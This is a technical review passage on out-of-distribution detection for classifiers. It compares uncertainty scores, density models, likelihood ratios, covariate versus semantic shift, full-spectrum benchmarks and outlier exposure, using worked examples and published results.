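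"Irreducible" is a little too strong. The oracle's boundary is flat, so a detector with a curved boundary, such as the Mahalanobis score, could in principle beat it using the same features. Earlier layers may also retain details that the final features lack. Still, the oracle trains on examples from the same OOD set it has to reject, so its errors are good evidence that the features contain little that separates OOD inputs from in-distribution ones.

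### The useful directions change with the OOD source

Sometimes the features of ID and OOD images do differ, but only along a few directions that have little effect on a general-purpose distance. The Mahalanobis score adds up squared deviations over all directions. If the features are Gaussian with unit variance in each of $d$ directions, the squared distance of an ID image from its class mean has an average of $d$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2d}$. Suppose OOD images differ only by a shift of 3 units along one direction. This adds 9 to the average squared distance.

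| Directions | Average for ID images | Standard deviation | Shift of 9, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| 500 | 500 | 31.6 | 0.28 |

The shift is easy to detect among 10 directions and nearly invisible among 500.

To see how much this matters in practice, Li and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, on ID and OOD features together. They kept the first 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever gave the Mahalanobis score its highest AUROC. If $A$ stands for AUROC, the score's total error then splits into three parts:

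$$1 - A_{\text{Mah}} = \underbrace{(1 - A_{\text{oracle}})}_{\text{features too similar}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{selected}} - A_{\text{Mah}})}_{\text{irrelevant directions}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{selected}})}_{\text{remainder}}$$

In an invented example, the AUROC is 0.75 for the ordinary score, 0.87 after selection and 0.90 for the oracle. The ordinary score's error of 0.25 then splits into 0.10 that remains even with the oracle, 0.12 that selection removes, and 0.03 that the oracle removes beyond selection. In the actual experiments, selecting directions raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two ViTs, it closed nearly the whole gap between the ordinary score and the oracle.

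A developer can't make this selection without OOD images, and the selection doesn't transfer to other OOD datasets. For the smaller ViT, the best 32 directions for ImageNet-OOD improved detection on that set but made it considerably worse on Textures and iNaturalist. Relative Mahalanobis and ViM are designed to reduce the influence of irrelevant directions using ID data alone. On ImageNet-OOD, they improved detection for the ResNets but did little for the ViTs or made their detection worse.

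This seems to be the strongest part of the argument. It doesn't depend on the oracle's flat boundary, and it explains why a method can outperform others on one OOD set and do worse than them on another.

### Doubt about the class

Scores such as MSP measure how unsure the classifier is about which known label to choose, which can differ from how likely the image is to be OOD. The classifier can be unsure about an in-distribution image or confident about an OOD one.

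A classifier can be unsure about an image even when it belongs to a known class. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, such as a desk with a keyboard and a mouse, but have only one official label. Li and colleagues used existing human annotations to find these photographs. Several classifiers were much less certain about them than about other ID images, and their uncertainty scores separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

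The reverse also happens on the "striped" class of Textures, where all the uncertainty scores they tried performed about as well as chance because the classifiers were often very confident about striped patterns. This example may overstate the problem, since some Textures images, like the striped zebra that Bitterwolf and colleagues found, show ImageNet objects that a detector should accept. But false positive rates were also high overall. Across 14 models and the three OOD sets, the average FPR95 was 66.5% for MSP and above 60% for the largest logit, entropy and energy.

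The researchers tested a language model trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It was 96.3% accurate on data like its training data. At the usual threshold, it also accepted as in-distribution at least 95% of sentence pairs from a collection based on image captions. But these pairs have the same three possible labels, so someone who defines OOD by the label list would want them accepted.

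### Would a better kind of uncertainty help?

A common response is that these scores mix the uncertainty of an ambiguous image, called aleatoric, with epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing which model is right, given limited data. One might expect epistemic uncertainty to grow for unfamiliar images. Bayesian methods represent it by considering many possible settings $\theta$ of the network's parameters, weighted by how well they fit the data. Writing $H$ for entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is, total uncertainty separates as

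$$\underbrace{H\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[p(y \mid x,\theta)]\big)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(p(y \mid x,\theta))\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(y;\theta)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

If two equally plausible networks both assign a photograph 50% to "cat" and 50% to "dog", the total uncertainty is one bit, all of it aleatoric. If one instead assigns 100% to "cat" and the other 100% to "dog", the average is still 50–50 and the total is still one bit, but all of it is epistemic.

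Li and colleagues object that epistemic uncertainty shrinks as ID data accumulate. With unlimited photographs of cats and dogs, only one setting of the parameters remains plausible. Epistemic uncertainty is then zero for every input, including aeroplanes, which are still OOD. They showed the start of this effect by training a Bayesian final layer, on top of fixed ResNet-18 features, to classify aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training set grew, OOD detection got worse and approached that of a single network without epistemic uncertainty.

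The experiment's setup favours their conclusion, since a single linear layer has few parameters and data pin them down quickly. In a more flexible network, many parameter settings can classify every cat and dog the same way and still classify aeroplanes differently, and even unlimited ID data need not remove that disagreement. The argument therefore shows that epistemic uncertainty differs from being OOD, but it doesn't show that epistemic uncertainty must fade in every kind of model. Even where the disagreement survives, its size depends on which networks a developer considers plausible and isn't tied to how often aeroplanes will appear.

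### Larger models

A larger model helps, but it may still not learn everything needed. Li and colleagues compared twelve models of different sizes, up to ViT-G/14 DINOv2, which was trained on an internet-scale collection of unlabeled images. It did much better than the small classifiers, with an FPR95 of 56% on ImageNet-OOD using MSP, against 77% for a ResNet-50. But the oracle still had more than 5% error on its features, and the best of six standard detection scores did much worse than the oracle. Selecting the useful directions closed much of that gap, so irrelevant features were still a problem at this scale.

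The improvement is consistent with the argument. A network trained only to separate cats from dogs need not learn to represent aeroplanes, but one trained on internet data has been trained on images of aeroplanes, fur seals and much else. In a wider comparison of 54 models, some that had been trained on ImageNet-21K had much higher AUROC on ImageNet-OOD, whose images come from ImageNet-21K. Li and colleagues attribute the increase to this overlap, but that explanation is uncertain because Bitterwolf and colleagues saw no substantial extra benefit for the OOD classes that such pre-training had covered. The more varied features may have mattered more than earlier exposure to the particular class.

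Combining features with logits, as ViM does, helped on Textures but not consistently elsewhere. Training with sample outliers improved detection of most new classes. Adding an "other" class worked only when the sample outliers resembled the later OOD inputs.

### Why density does not settle it

If a classifier learns the wrong thing, one alternative is to model the images themselves. A generative model can estimate the density $p_{\text{in}}(x)$, which measures how concentrated the ID images are around $x$. One could then reject an image when this density is low.

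The difficulty is that low density under one source doesn't mean that the image came from another. By Bayes' rule, if a share $\pi$ of the inputs is OOD,

$$P(\text{OOD} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{1-\pi}{\pi\,L(x)}}$$

The probability rises with the likelihood ratio $L(x)$, and a generative model of ID images supplies only its denominator, $p_{\text{in}}(x)$. Li and colleagues illustrate the problem with inputs that are single numbers. ID inputs follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and OOD inputs follow a Gaussian with mean 2 and variance 1, so the ratio is $L(x) = e^{2x-2}$. If half the inputs are OOD, some values are:

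| $x$ | ID density | $L(x)$ | Probability of being OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.054 | 0.0025 | 0.2% |
| 0 | 0.399 | 0.14 | 12% |
| 1 | 0.242 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.054 | 7.4 | 88% |

The inputs −2 and 2 have the same ID density, so a density detector must treat them alike, although one is almost certainly ID and the other is probably OOD.

Suppose a developer models the ID data with a Gaussian of variance 1 and an adjustable mean $\mu$. Detection by density has an AUROC of 0.855 with the correct mean of 0, and 0.919 with a wrong mean of −1. As Li and colleagues point out, the best choice for detection is to let $\mu$ go to minus infinity, which makes the model infinitely bad as a description of the ID data. The detector then ranks inputs by value, in the same order as $L(x)$, and its AUROC approaches the maximum of 0.921. The error helps only because it moves the model away from the OOD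 data. If the OOD inputs were centred on −2, the model with mean −1 would perform at chance.

Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, give an example where density does worse than chance. The ID inputs are the same as before, but the OOD inputs cluster tightly around 0, with a standard deviation of, say, 0.1. Most OOD inputs therefore fall where the ID density is highest, and density has an AUROC of about 0.06. The likelihood ratio reverses the ranking by rejecting the inputs nearest 0, and its AUROC is 0.94. Zhang and Wischik accept low density as a reasonable test for outliers, meaning unusual members of a single source, but object to using it to compare two sources.

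*Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) describes this behaviour in an image model that was trained on pictures of clothing but assigned higher likelihood to handwritten digits than to clothing.

Density also depends on how one writes the data down. Suppose a source produces squares whose side lengths are uniformly distributed between 0 and 2. Measured by side length, every square has a density of 0.5. Measured by area, a square with side 0.5 has a density of 0.5 and a square with side 2 has a density of 0.125. Nothing about the squares has changed, but the large one now looks unusual. In general, an invertible change of coordinates $f$ gives

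$$p_{f}(f(x)) = \frac{p(x)}{|\det J_f(x)|}$$

where the determinant of $J_f$, the matrix of partial derivatives of $f$, measures how much the change stretches the space near $x$. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, prove that, under mild conditions, suitable coordinates can give every point the same density or rank the points in any chosen order. The likelihood ratio doesn't have this problem, because the same factor divides both densities and cancels.

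Some researchers replace density with typicality, a measure of whether an input lies where most of the probability is. For example, in a standard Gaussian with a large number of dimensions $d$, nearly all points lie at a distance of about $\sqrt{d}$ from the centre, so the centre is atypical even though its density is highest. But the average of a point's coordinates is usually close to 0, and the centre is typical by that measure. Li and colleagues conclude that typicality also depends on a choice of which properties matter.

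### When density is enough

The examples above count against density only if the two sources overlap, as Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) note in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*. If the ID source could never produce an OOD image, the true ID density is zero on every OOD image, in any coordinates, and a perfect model would detect them all without any knowledge of the OOD source. They think this is plausible for CIFAR-10 and house numbers, since nobody would expect to find a house number among photographs of animals and vehicles, however many one collected. They therefore attribute the failures to estimation error, though they accept that nobody can test whether the sources overlap.

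Their arithmetic shows how small such an error can be. If there are a million equally likely ID images and 100 OOD images that the ID source never produces, a model can get the ranking completely wrong by moving one ten-thousandth of the total probability from the ID images to the OOD ones. Each OOD image then has a probability of one in a million, slightly more than any ID image. Yet the model would generate an OOD image only once in 10,000 attempts, and its average log-probability on ID images would fall only from −13.8155 to −13.8156. Somebody who checked the model's samples or its fit to ID data would probably not notice the error.

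This weakens some of the opposing evidence. Li and colleagues fitted Gaussian models to ImageNet features and found that detection improved steadily as they made the fit worse. They also found that larger generative models of celebrity faces, which fitted faces better, were not consistently better at detecting CIFAR-10 images. These results show that a better average fit doesn't guarantee better detection, but estimation error could still be the cause, because the errors that matter for detection barely affect the average.

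Where sources do overlap, the two papers agree. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath treated one generative model as the true source, so that they knew its density exactly, and trained a second model on 40,000 of its samples. The second model detected photographs of celebrities with an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.96 for the true density. They also give an example in which density does no better than chance. In a two-dimensional Gaussian, density depends only on the distance from the centre, so an OOD source that moves every ID point around its circle onto one diagonal line has the same densities as the ID source.

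How common overlap is depends on the images. OpenOOD's Definition 1 rules it out for pairs of images and labels, and it seems unlikely between photographs of cats and clear photographs of aeroplanes. But a blurred photograph that could show a dog or a fox might come from either source. For such images, even perfect knowledge of the ID density can't replace the ratio.

### What an uncertainty score assumes about the unknown

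Zhang and Wischik prefer to treat every score as a likelihood ratio with some stand-in for the unknown OOD source. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the true ratio accepts the fewest OOD inputs for any given share of ID inputs rejected, so it has the highest possible AUROC. Assuming that OOD inputs are spread evenly everywhere gives a density detector. Other methods use a collection of general images, or an image compressor, as the stand-in.

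They apply the same idea to detectors that reject images with high class entropy $H(y \mid x)$. Such a detector behaves like a likelihood ratio whose stand-in is

$$p_{\text{out}}(x) \propto e^{H(y \mid x)}\,p_{\text{in}}(x)$$

They don't say what this source would look like, but the cat-and-dog classifier suggests an answer. A photograph with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 gets a factor of 1.06, and one with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 gets a factor of 2. The imagined source therefore also produces cats and dogs, with the ambiguous ones up to about twice as common. It produces no aeroplanes if the ID source produces none, because the formula multiplies by $p_{\text{in}}(x)$. An entropy detector is thus the best detector when the foreign images are unclear cats and dogs, which is close to what Li and colleagues mean by the wrong question.

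### A different distribution from which?

So far, all sides have assumed that "a different distribution" means something definite. Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, reject that phrase as a definition of OOD data. They are mainly concerned that researchers who want models to work on OOD data may report progress that holds only for one kind of difference.

The same complaint applies to detection. Suppose one animal shelter houses equal numbers of cats and dogs, another has 60% cats, and their photographs are otherwise alike. The two distributions still differ, so every photograph from the second shelter is literally OOD relative to the first. With equal numbers of photographs from each, a cat has a 55% chance of coming from the second shelter and a dog has a 44% chance. A perfect detector would report these probabilities, but nobody would want a classifier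 to reject cats because of them.

Farquhar and Gal distinguish four types of OOD data: transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions. On a natural reading of the names, brightened photographs of cats come from a transformed distribution, photographs from another shelter come from a related one, aeroplanes belong to the complement of cats and dogs, and artificially constructed images are synthetic. A user might want the classifier to label the first two kinds and reject aeroplanes, so a single instruction to reject whatever is "different" won't work.

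Li and colleagues accept part of this. They separate changes of class from changes of appearance, and say that the user ultimately decides what counts as OOD. They give the example of a collection with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common, an average dog breed is 100 times rarer than an average cat breed, so a model of breed frequencies would make every dog look like an outlier. A user who wants to detect other animals needs a coarser description, in which "dog" is a single common category. But to choose that description, the user must already have decided which differences matter. The question they say existing methods miss is therefore less complete than their title suggests, because somebody has to specify the other distribution, or at least the relevant differences, before it has a useful answer.

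The problem is worse for language models, because their training text is too large for anyone to say precisely what it leaves out. *Safeguarding large language models*, a 2025 survey, says that a general definition of OOD for them is very difficult and perhaps impossible. It considers the task more feasible in a specific application, where OOD can mean irrelevant to the job.

### How far the objection reaches

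Defenders can point out that the usual methods often work. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out of Distribution Detection* (Mukhoti, 2023) described results on the standard benchmarks of the time as already near perfect, and Hendrycks and Gimpel's plain MSP beat chance on everything they tried. A quantity can be useful without being the one we want to know, as when a doctor takes a patient's temperature to look for infection.

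The comparison also shows what is missing. Doctors know from many past patients how temperature relates to infection and when it misleads. A developer who has never met the future OOD inputs has no such record, and the experiments on feature directions suggest that success with one kind of input is a poor guide to the next. Benchmark results refute the claim that these scores are useless, but they leave the claim about what the scores measure standing. (Li and colleagues themselves acknowledge reasonable benchmark results, and recommend extensive pre-training to anyone who does use a classifier.)

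Another reply is that rejecting an ambiguous ID image is a fault only if the system should accept labels that are likely to be wrong. Guérin and colleagues would consider a low score for Cat 2 correct. This answers much of the evidence about class uncertainty, but the photographs with several objects are harder to judge. When a classifier gives "desk" and "keyboard" similar scores, either label may be right, so rejecting the image could discard a correct label. If only the official label counts, the same rejection may prevent an error.

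The reply does not address confident mistakes. A dog that a network labels "truck" as confidently as it labels real trucks is a new class on the first view, an error on the second, and an input to reject on the third under any realistic penalty. Li and colleagues' argument is strongest for these inputs, because they should be rejected under every definition but the classifier's outputs give no reason to reject them.

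Under their argument, a classifier is still useful for estimating $e(x)$, while a separate component estimates $L(x)$. *Dense Out-of-Distribution Detection by Robust Learning on Synthetic Negative Data* (2024) uses the term "feature collapse" for cases where known and foreign inputs become indistinguishable in the features. Training a network on examples of what to reject can reduce this collapse. Those examples come from real datasets or from generative models, and in either case a developer has to decide what they should look like.

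## Does a change of appearance count if the class stays the same?

A pencil sketch of a cat comes from a different source than the photographs used to train the cat-and-dog classifier, but its true label is still "cat". Researchers who study generalisation, meaning how well a model handles inputs that differ from its training data, want the classifier to output that label, while those who want a detector to flag any change of source want the system to reject the sketch. A developer who trains a network on examples of what to reject has to decide whether to include the sketch.

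### Three verdicts on one sketch

Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, found both policies in earlier work and proposed a third, rejecting a shifted input only when the classifier in use mislabels it. Suppose classifier A labels the sketch "cat" and classifier B labels it "dog".

| What the system should reject | Verdict with classifier A | Verdict with classifier B |
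|---|---|---|
| Only new classes | accept | accept |
| Every shift | reject | reject |
| Whatever this classifier mislabels | accept | reject |

The third policy is the error target of Guérin and colleagues, who had already shown with brightened photographs that accuracy can fall gradually as appearance changes. Averly and Chao point out when the other two policies would be right. Accepting every shifted image is right if the classifier labels them all correctly, and rejecting every one is right if it labels none correctly.

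Real classifiers fall in between. Averly and Chao tested several, including an ordinary ResNet-50 and versions of CLIP, on sketches of ImageNet classes (ImageNet-Sketch) and on cartoons, paintings and other renditions of them (ImageNet-R). They also counted how many of these images MSP accepted at a threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary ImageNet photographs.

| Classifier | Sketches: labelled correctly / accepted | Renditions: labelled correctly / accepted |
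|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 24.1% / 65.7% | 36.2% / 71.6% |
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | 35.5% / 78.4% | 60.6% / 92.3% |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 59.6% / 87.4% | 87.7% / 96.1% |

If acting on a wrong label and discarding a correct one are equally bad, whether it is better to accept every rendition or reject every one depends on the classifier. With the ordinary ResNet-50, accepting them all is a mistake for 63.8% of renditions and rejecting them all is a mistake for 36.2%. With the largest CLIP model, the figures are 12.3% for accepting and 87.7% for rejecting. In the table, the classifiers that handle shifted images best are also the ones whose MSP rejects the fewest of them, so anyone who wants to reject every shifted image would rate the detector worse as the classifier improves.

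Averly and Chao also found that classifiers with higher accuracy on shifted images made it easier to pick out the correctly labelled ones, and they see this as a link between generalisation and detection. Part of that relation is arithmetic. They measured success by the F1 score, and a detector that simply accepts everything has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the accuracy $a$, which gives

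$$F_1 = \frac{2a}{1+a}$$

That value is 0.39 for the ResNet-50 on sketches and 0.93 for the largest CLIP model on renditions, although the detector does nothing in either case. Their comparison of different scores on the same classifier avoids this problem, and MSP generally did best in it.

Someone who defines OOD by the label list can reply that labelling the sketch "dog" is a fault in classifier B that the developer should fix by training a better one. Whether the sketch is OOD then has the same answer for A and B. But until B is replaced, anyone using it still has to decide whether to act on the label "dog".

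Rejecting every shift can also be useful, because a sudden change in appearance may mean that a camera has failed, and an operator may want to know about it even while the labels remain correct. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) aims to detect the change of appearance itself. It splits each image into a low-frequency part, which holds broad shapes and shading, and a high-frequency part, which holds fine detail. Under covariate shift, the broad parts keep the same distribution but the fine detail that accompanies them changes. Under semantic shift, the broad parts change and the detail that accompanies them stays roughly as before. Grain in a photograph fits the first description well, but a pencil sketch of a cat changes both the shading and the detail, so it doesn't clearly fit either one.

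### What the newer scores respond to

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, call OOD detection "notoriously ill-defined" and ask what modern detectors actually detect. Most tests can't show this because their new classes come from a different image collection, so class and appearance change together. The ImageNet-OOD set, which Li and colleagues later used, changes the class while keeping the appearance as close as possible to ImageNet's.

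To build it, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky started from ImageNet-21K, whose images were collected by the same process as those in the thousand ImageNet classes. They removed those thousand classes and every broader or narrower class in WordNet. Because "ice cream" is an ImageNet class, they also removed "frozen dessert". They removed all living things because WordNet arranges them inconsistently. It doesn't list "herbivore" as a broader class than "cattle", for example, although pictures of herbivores include cattle. They then spent 20 hours choosing 637 classes that a person could tell apart from ImageNet's, which ruled out pairs such as viola and violin, and another 6 hours checking for mislabelled images.

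Whether an image shows a new class or a familiar class with a new appearance depends partly on which categories one takes the classifier to have learned. A classifier that learned to separate dogs from vehicles may in effect have learned to separate animals from vehicles. A cat is a new class on the label list, but it could also count as a familiar class, "animal", with an unfamiliar appearance. To keep such cases out of a test set, researchers widened each ImageNet class to a more general category that was still distinct from the other classes, and left out candidates that fell inside it. This is a sensible way to build a test set, but a deployed system may still be given images like the cat.

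The table gives AUROC in percent for six of the nine scores they evaluated on 13 networks. One of the six, ASH-B, modifies the features. In every column, the images named first should score higher than images of new classes. The corrupted images, renditions and sketches all show ImageNet classes, so on the label-list view a detector should accept them.

| Score | Ordinary photos vs OpenImage-O | Ordinary photos vs ImageNet-OOD | Corrupted photos vs ImageNet-OOD | Renditions vs ImageNet-OOD | Sketches vs ImageNet-OOD |
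|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6 | 79.8 | 55.5 | 48.0 | 46.4 |
| Largest logit | 87.9 | 80.5 | 52.3 | 40.4 | 41.0 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 79.9 | 51.5 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| ViM | 88.9 | 79.8 | 46.4 | 35.9 | 31.8 |
| ASH-B | 90.1 | 79.5 | 51.5 | 46.2 | 41.8 |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0 | 64.8 | 43.6 | 37.8 | 30.7 |

On OpenImage-O, whose images come from a different source, ASH-B beat MSP by 5.5 points. On ImageNet-OOD that lead disappeared, and the best of the nine scores beat MSP by less than one point. Much of the apparent progress in detecting new classes may therefore have come from detecting differences in appearance. But the two test sets also contain different classes, and ImageNet-OOD has no animals or plants, so appearance may not explain the whole gap between the results.

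The last two columns are below 50 for every score. With ViM, an image of a new class scores higher than a sketch of a known class about 68% of the time. MSP also does poorly, but better than the others.

Some of these low scores are appropriate, since ImageNet classifiers mislabel many sketches. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky therefore repeated the comparison, this time testing whether each method accepted the images the classifier labelled correctly and rejected the rest. MSP then had the highest AUROC of the nine methods in all five comparisons. On sketches against new classes, for example, MSP scored 76.8 and ViM 64.7.

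On ordinary photographs, the largest logit beats MSP by 0.7 points when only new classes should be rejected but trails it by 2.8 points when errors should be rejected as well. The two scores rank the new-class images almost identically. The largest logit's advantage comes from giving higher scores to ordinary photographs that the classifier mislabels.

Renditions such as sketches and cartoons might be easier to detect than new classes only because they are further from the training photographs. To check, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky measured each image's distance to the nearest ImageNet photograph, using features from a separate network trained without labels on other images. At similar distances, Energy, ViM and ReAct still detected renditions more easily than new classes.

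In a single example, every score ranked a photograph of an ostrich above 99% of the ImageNet-OOD images. The network still labelled a zoomed-in version correctly with 98% confidence, and MSP still ranked it above 95% of those images, but ViM and ReAct ranked it above only about 61%.

They also ran several scores on networks with random weights. An untrained network has no training distribution, so they expected an AUROC of about 0.5 for every kind of image. The AUROC was near 0.5 for new classes, but the scores rated blurred images as foreign and noisy images as familiar. These scores evidently respond to properties such as blur even when the network has learned no classes.

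### The same split in text

Two years earlier, Arora, Huang and He had found in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) that the better kind of detector depends on the kind of shift. They divide a text into semantic features $s$, which are related to its label, and background features $b$, which are not. In a review that a classifier must label positive or negative, "best" is a semantic feature, and "film" or "book" is a background one. If the two kinds of feature are independent, both overall and within each class, then

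$$p(x) = p(s)\,p(b), \qquad p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(s \mid y)\,p(b)\,p(y)}{p(s)\,p(b)} = \frac{p(s \mid y)\,p(y)}{p(s)}$$

The background term cancels from the class probability but stays in the density. Suppose wording typical of book reviews is a thousand times rarer in the training data than wording typical of film reviews. A book review with the same semantic features as a film review then has a thousandth of the density but the same class probabilities. A density score should therefore detect the change, but MSP should not.

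Arora and colleagues tested this on 14 pairs of English datasets. They computed MSP from RoBERTa, a language model fine-tuned as a classifier, and estimated density with GPT-2, a text-generating model of similar size. In the two pairs with new classes, MSP won by 78.9 to 60.2 and by 88.8 to 75.4 (AUROC in percent). In the other 12 pairs the background changed, and density won 11 of them. Four of those 12 show why a win for density can be a mixed blessing:

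| Training data | New source | AUROC, density | AUROC, MSP | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | Business reviews (Yelp) | 98.7 | 57.5 | +0.6 points |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | Film reviews (SST-2) | 98.9 | 85.9 | −9.3 points |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 96.7 | 75.6 | −12.2 points |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | Sentence pairs (RTE) | 68.0 | 76.5 | −8.3 points |

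In the first row, the density score separates business reviews from film reviews almost perfectly, although the classifier labels the business reviews slightly more accurately. The density score's AUROC is nearly the same in the second row, where accuracy fell by 9.3 points. A high AUROC therefore shows that the source has changed, but not whether the labels are still usable. In the first row, density is the better choice for someone who wants to reject every shift, while MSP is better for someone who wants the business reviews labelled, because its near-chance AUROC means that it mostly accepts them.

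The evidence on new classes is limited because only two pairs contain any, although a simulation with artificial data gave consistent results. Arora and colleagues also use "semantic shift" for film reviews that people had edited to reverse the sentiment, even though these are still either positive or negative and so contain no new class. Both scores did poorly on these reviews, at 63.7 for MSP and 53.5 for density.

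Density can also miss a shift. On sentence pairs built around antonyms, its AUROC was 4.5, because the two sentences in each pair are almost the same and language models assign high probability to repetition. A larger version of RoBERTa detected a change of background much better than the smaller one, probably because it had learned some background features. The cancellation in the formula is only approximate for real classifiers.

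### Full-spectrum detection

If a sketch of a cat should count as in-distribution, a benchmark ought to penalise a detector for rejecting it. Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, noted that existing tests either left such inputs out or treated them as OOD. Their full-spectrum benchmark counts covariate-shifted inputs as in-distribution, so a good detector must accept them while rejecting both near and far OOD inputs.

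They built three benchmarks. In the simplest, a network learns handwritten digits, and the system must then accept digits from house numbers and reject pictures of clothing. The energy score failed to separate the house numbers from the clothing and accepted nearly everything. In the most practical benchmark, a network learns to recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays from one source, and the system must accept chest X-rays from two other sources and reject X-rays of bones. However, the chest X-rays from the other sources are all of infected patients, so they can't be used to test whether the classifier still distinguishes infected patients from healthy ones.

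Yang, Zhou and Liu also proposed a score for this setting. They compute the density of a network's final features $z$, which reflect both content and style, and divide it by the density of simple statistics $n$ from the first layer, which mostly reflect style:

$$S(x) = \log p(z) - \log p(n)$$

If content and style are independent, dividing the combined density by the style density leaves only the content density. Suppose the sketch's content has a density of 0.2, the same as for a photograph of a cat, but its style has a density of 0.01 and the photograph's has 0.5. The combined densities are 0.002 and 0.1, which makes the sketch look out-of-distribution. After division, both are 0.2. The method depends on the independence assumption and on the first layer capturing only style. Because an unusual style alone does not lower the score, this detector would be a poor choice for anyone who wants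 to detect every shift.

Later benchmarks, including OpenOOD v1.5 by Zhang and colleagues, adopted the idea. *Diffusion based Semantic Outlier Generation via Nuisance Awareness for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) counts corrupted images, renditions and a newly collected set of ordinary photographs as ID in its full-spectrum test.

Full-spectrum tests bring detection closer to the goal of generalisation, but they require the system to accept every shifted image of a known class, including those the classifier gets wrong. With the ordinary ResNet-50, a perfect full-spectrum detector would accept all the sketches, even though the classifier mislabels about 76% of them.

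### Does training for detection harm generalisation?

A post-hoc score cannot change the classifier's labels, so it can harm generalisation only by withholding correct ones. Methods that retrain the network can also change the labels. The best-known of these is outlier exposure, which adds a set of sample outliers to the training data and teaches the network to be unsure about them. Li and colleagues write its loss as

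$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[\ell_{\text{CE}}(f(x), y)\big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\big[\ell_{\text{CE}}(f(x'), u)\big]$$

Here $\ell_{\text{CE}}$ is cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, and $u$ gives the same probability to each of the $K$ known classes. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much the outliers affect training. For the cat-and-dog classifier, an outlier with output probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 1.20, and one with 0.5 and 0.5 has the minimum, 0.69. If the classifier becomes as unsure about unfamiliar-looking cats as it is about outliers, it may start to mislabel them.

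In a 2025 comparison, Li and colleagues trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way and another with outlier exposure. The second was better at detecting most kinds of new class, though not handwritten digits, which look quite unlike the sample outliers. But it was less accurate than the first on ordinary images, and more than 10% less accurate on covariate-shifted images.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, had reported similar losses a year earlier and tried to explain them with a theorem. Write $\mathcal{L}_{\text{shift}}$ for the average cross-entropy on covariate-shifted inputs and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{unsure}}$ for the outlier term of the loss, averaged over the new-class inputs in the test. Then

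$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{shift}} \;\ge\; C - \sqrt{2}\,\big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{unsure}} - \log K\big)^{1/2} - 2d$$

The lowest possible value of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{unsure}}$ is $\log K$, which a network reaches by giving every class the same probability. As training brings the loss closer to that value, the middle term shrinks towards zero and the lower limit on $\mathcal{L}_{\text{shift}}$ rises. The quantity $d$ is the largest amount by which the disagreement between any two networks of the chosen kind on shifted inputs can exceed their disagreement on new-class inputs, and $C$ is a constant that depends on the data and the kind of network. Intuitively, if a network can't treat sketches of cats very differently from photographs of foxes, training it to be unsure about the foxes will also make it unsure about the sketches.

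The theorem has two gaps. First, if $d$ is large, the lower limit can fall below zero, where it rules nothing out. Zhang, Feng and colleagues reply that some new classes closely resemble known ones, so $d$ should be limited. Second, cross-entropy measures confidence as well as correctness. If a classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.99 for a sketch of a cat, its loss is 0.01. If the probability is 0.55, the loss is 0.60, but the label is still "cat". A higher loss doesn't necessarily mean lower accuracy, so the claim that accuracy falls depends on the experiments.

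In those experiments, Zhang, Feng and colleagues added noise to the test images and compared several training methods. The table includes their own remedy, decoupled uncertainty learning (DUL).

| Training data and method | Accuracy, ordinary images | Accuracy, noisy images | FPR95, new classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no outliers, MSP | 96.1% | 87.4% | 42.0% |
| CIFAR-10, outlier exposure | 96.0% | 72.6% | 6.6% |
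| CIFAR-10, DUL | 96.0% | 88.0% | 5.9% |
| ImageNet-200, no outliers, MSP | 85.2% | 74.8% | 58.2% |
| ImageNet-200, outlier exposure | 84.9% | 74.8% | 53.6% |
| ImageNet-200, DUL | 85.7% | 75.6% | 49.1% |

On CIFAR-10, outlier exposure greatly improved detection and hardly affected accuracy on ordinary images, but it lowered accuracy on noisy images by nearly 15 points. With a different set of sample outliers, the drop was about 7 points. On ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, none of the methods lowered accuracy on noisy images by more than about 1.5 points, but they also improved detection much less.

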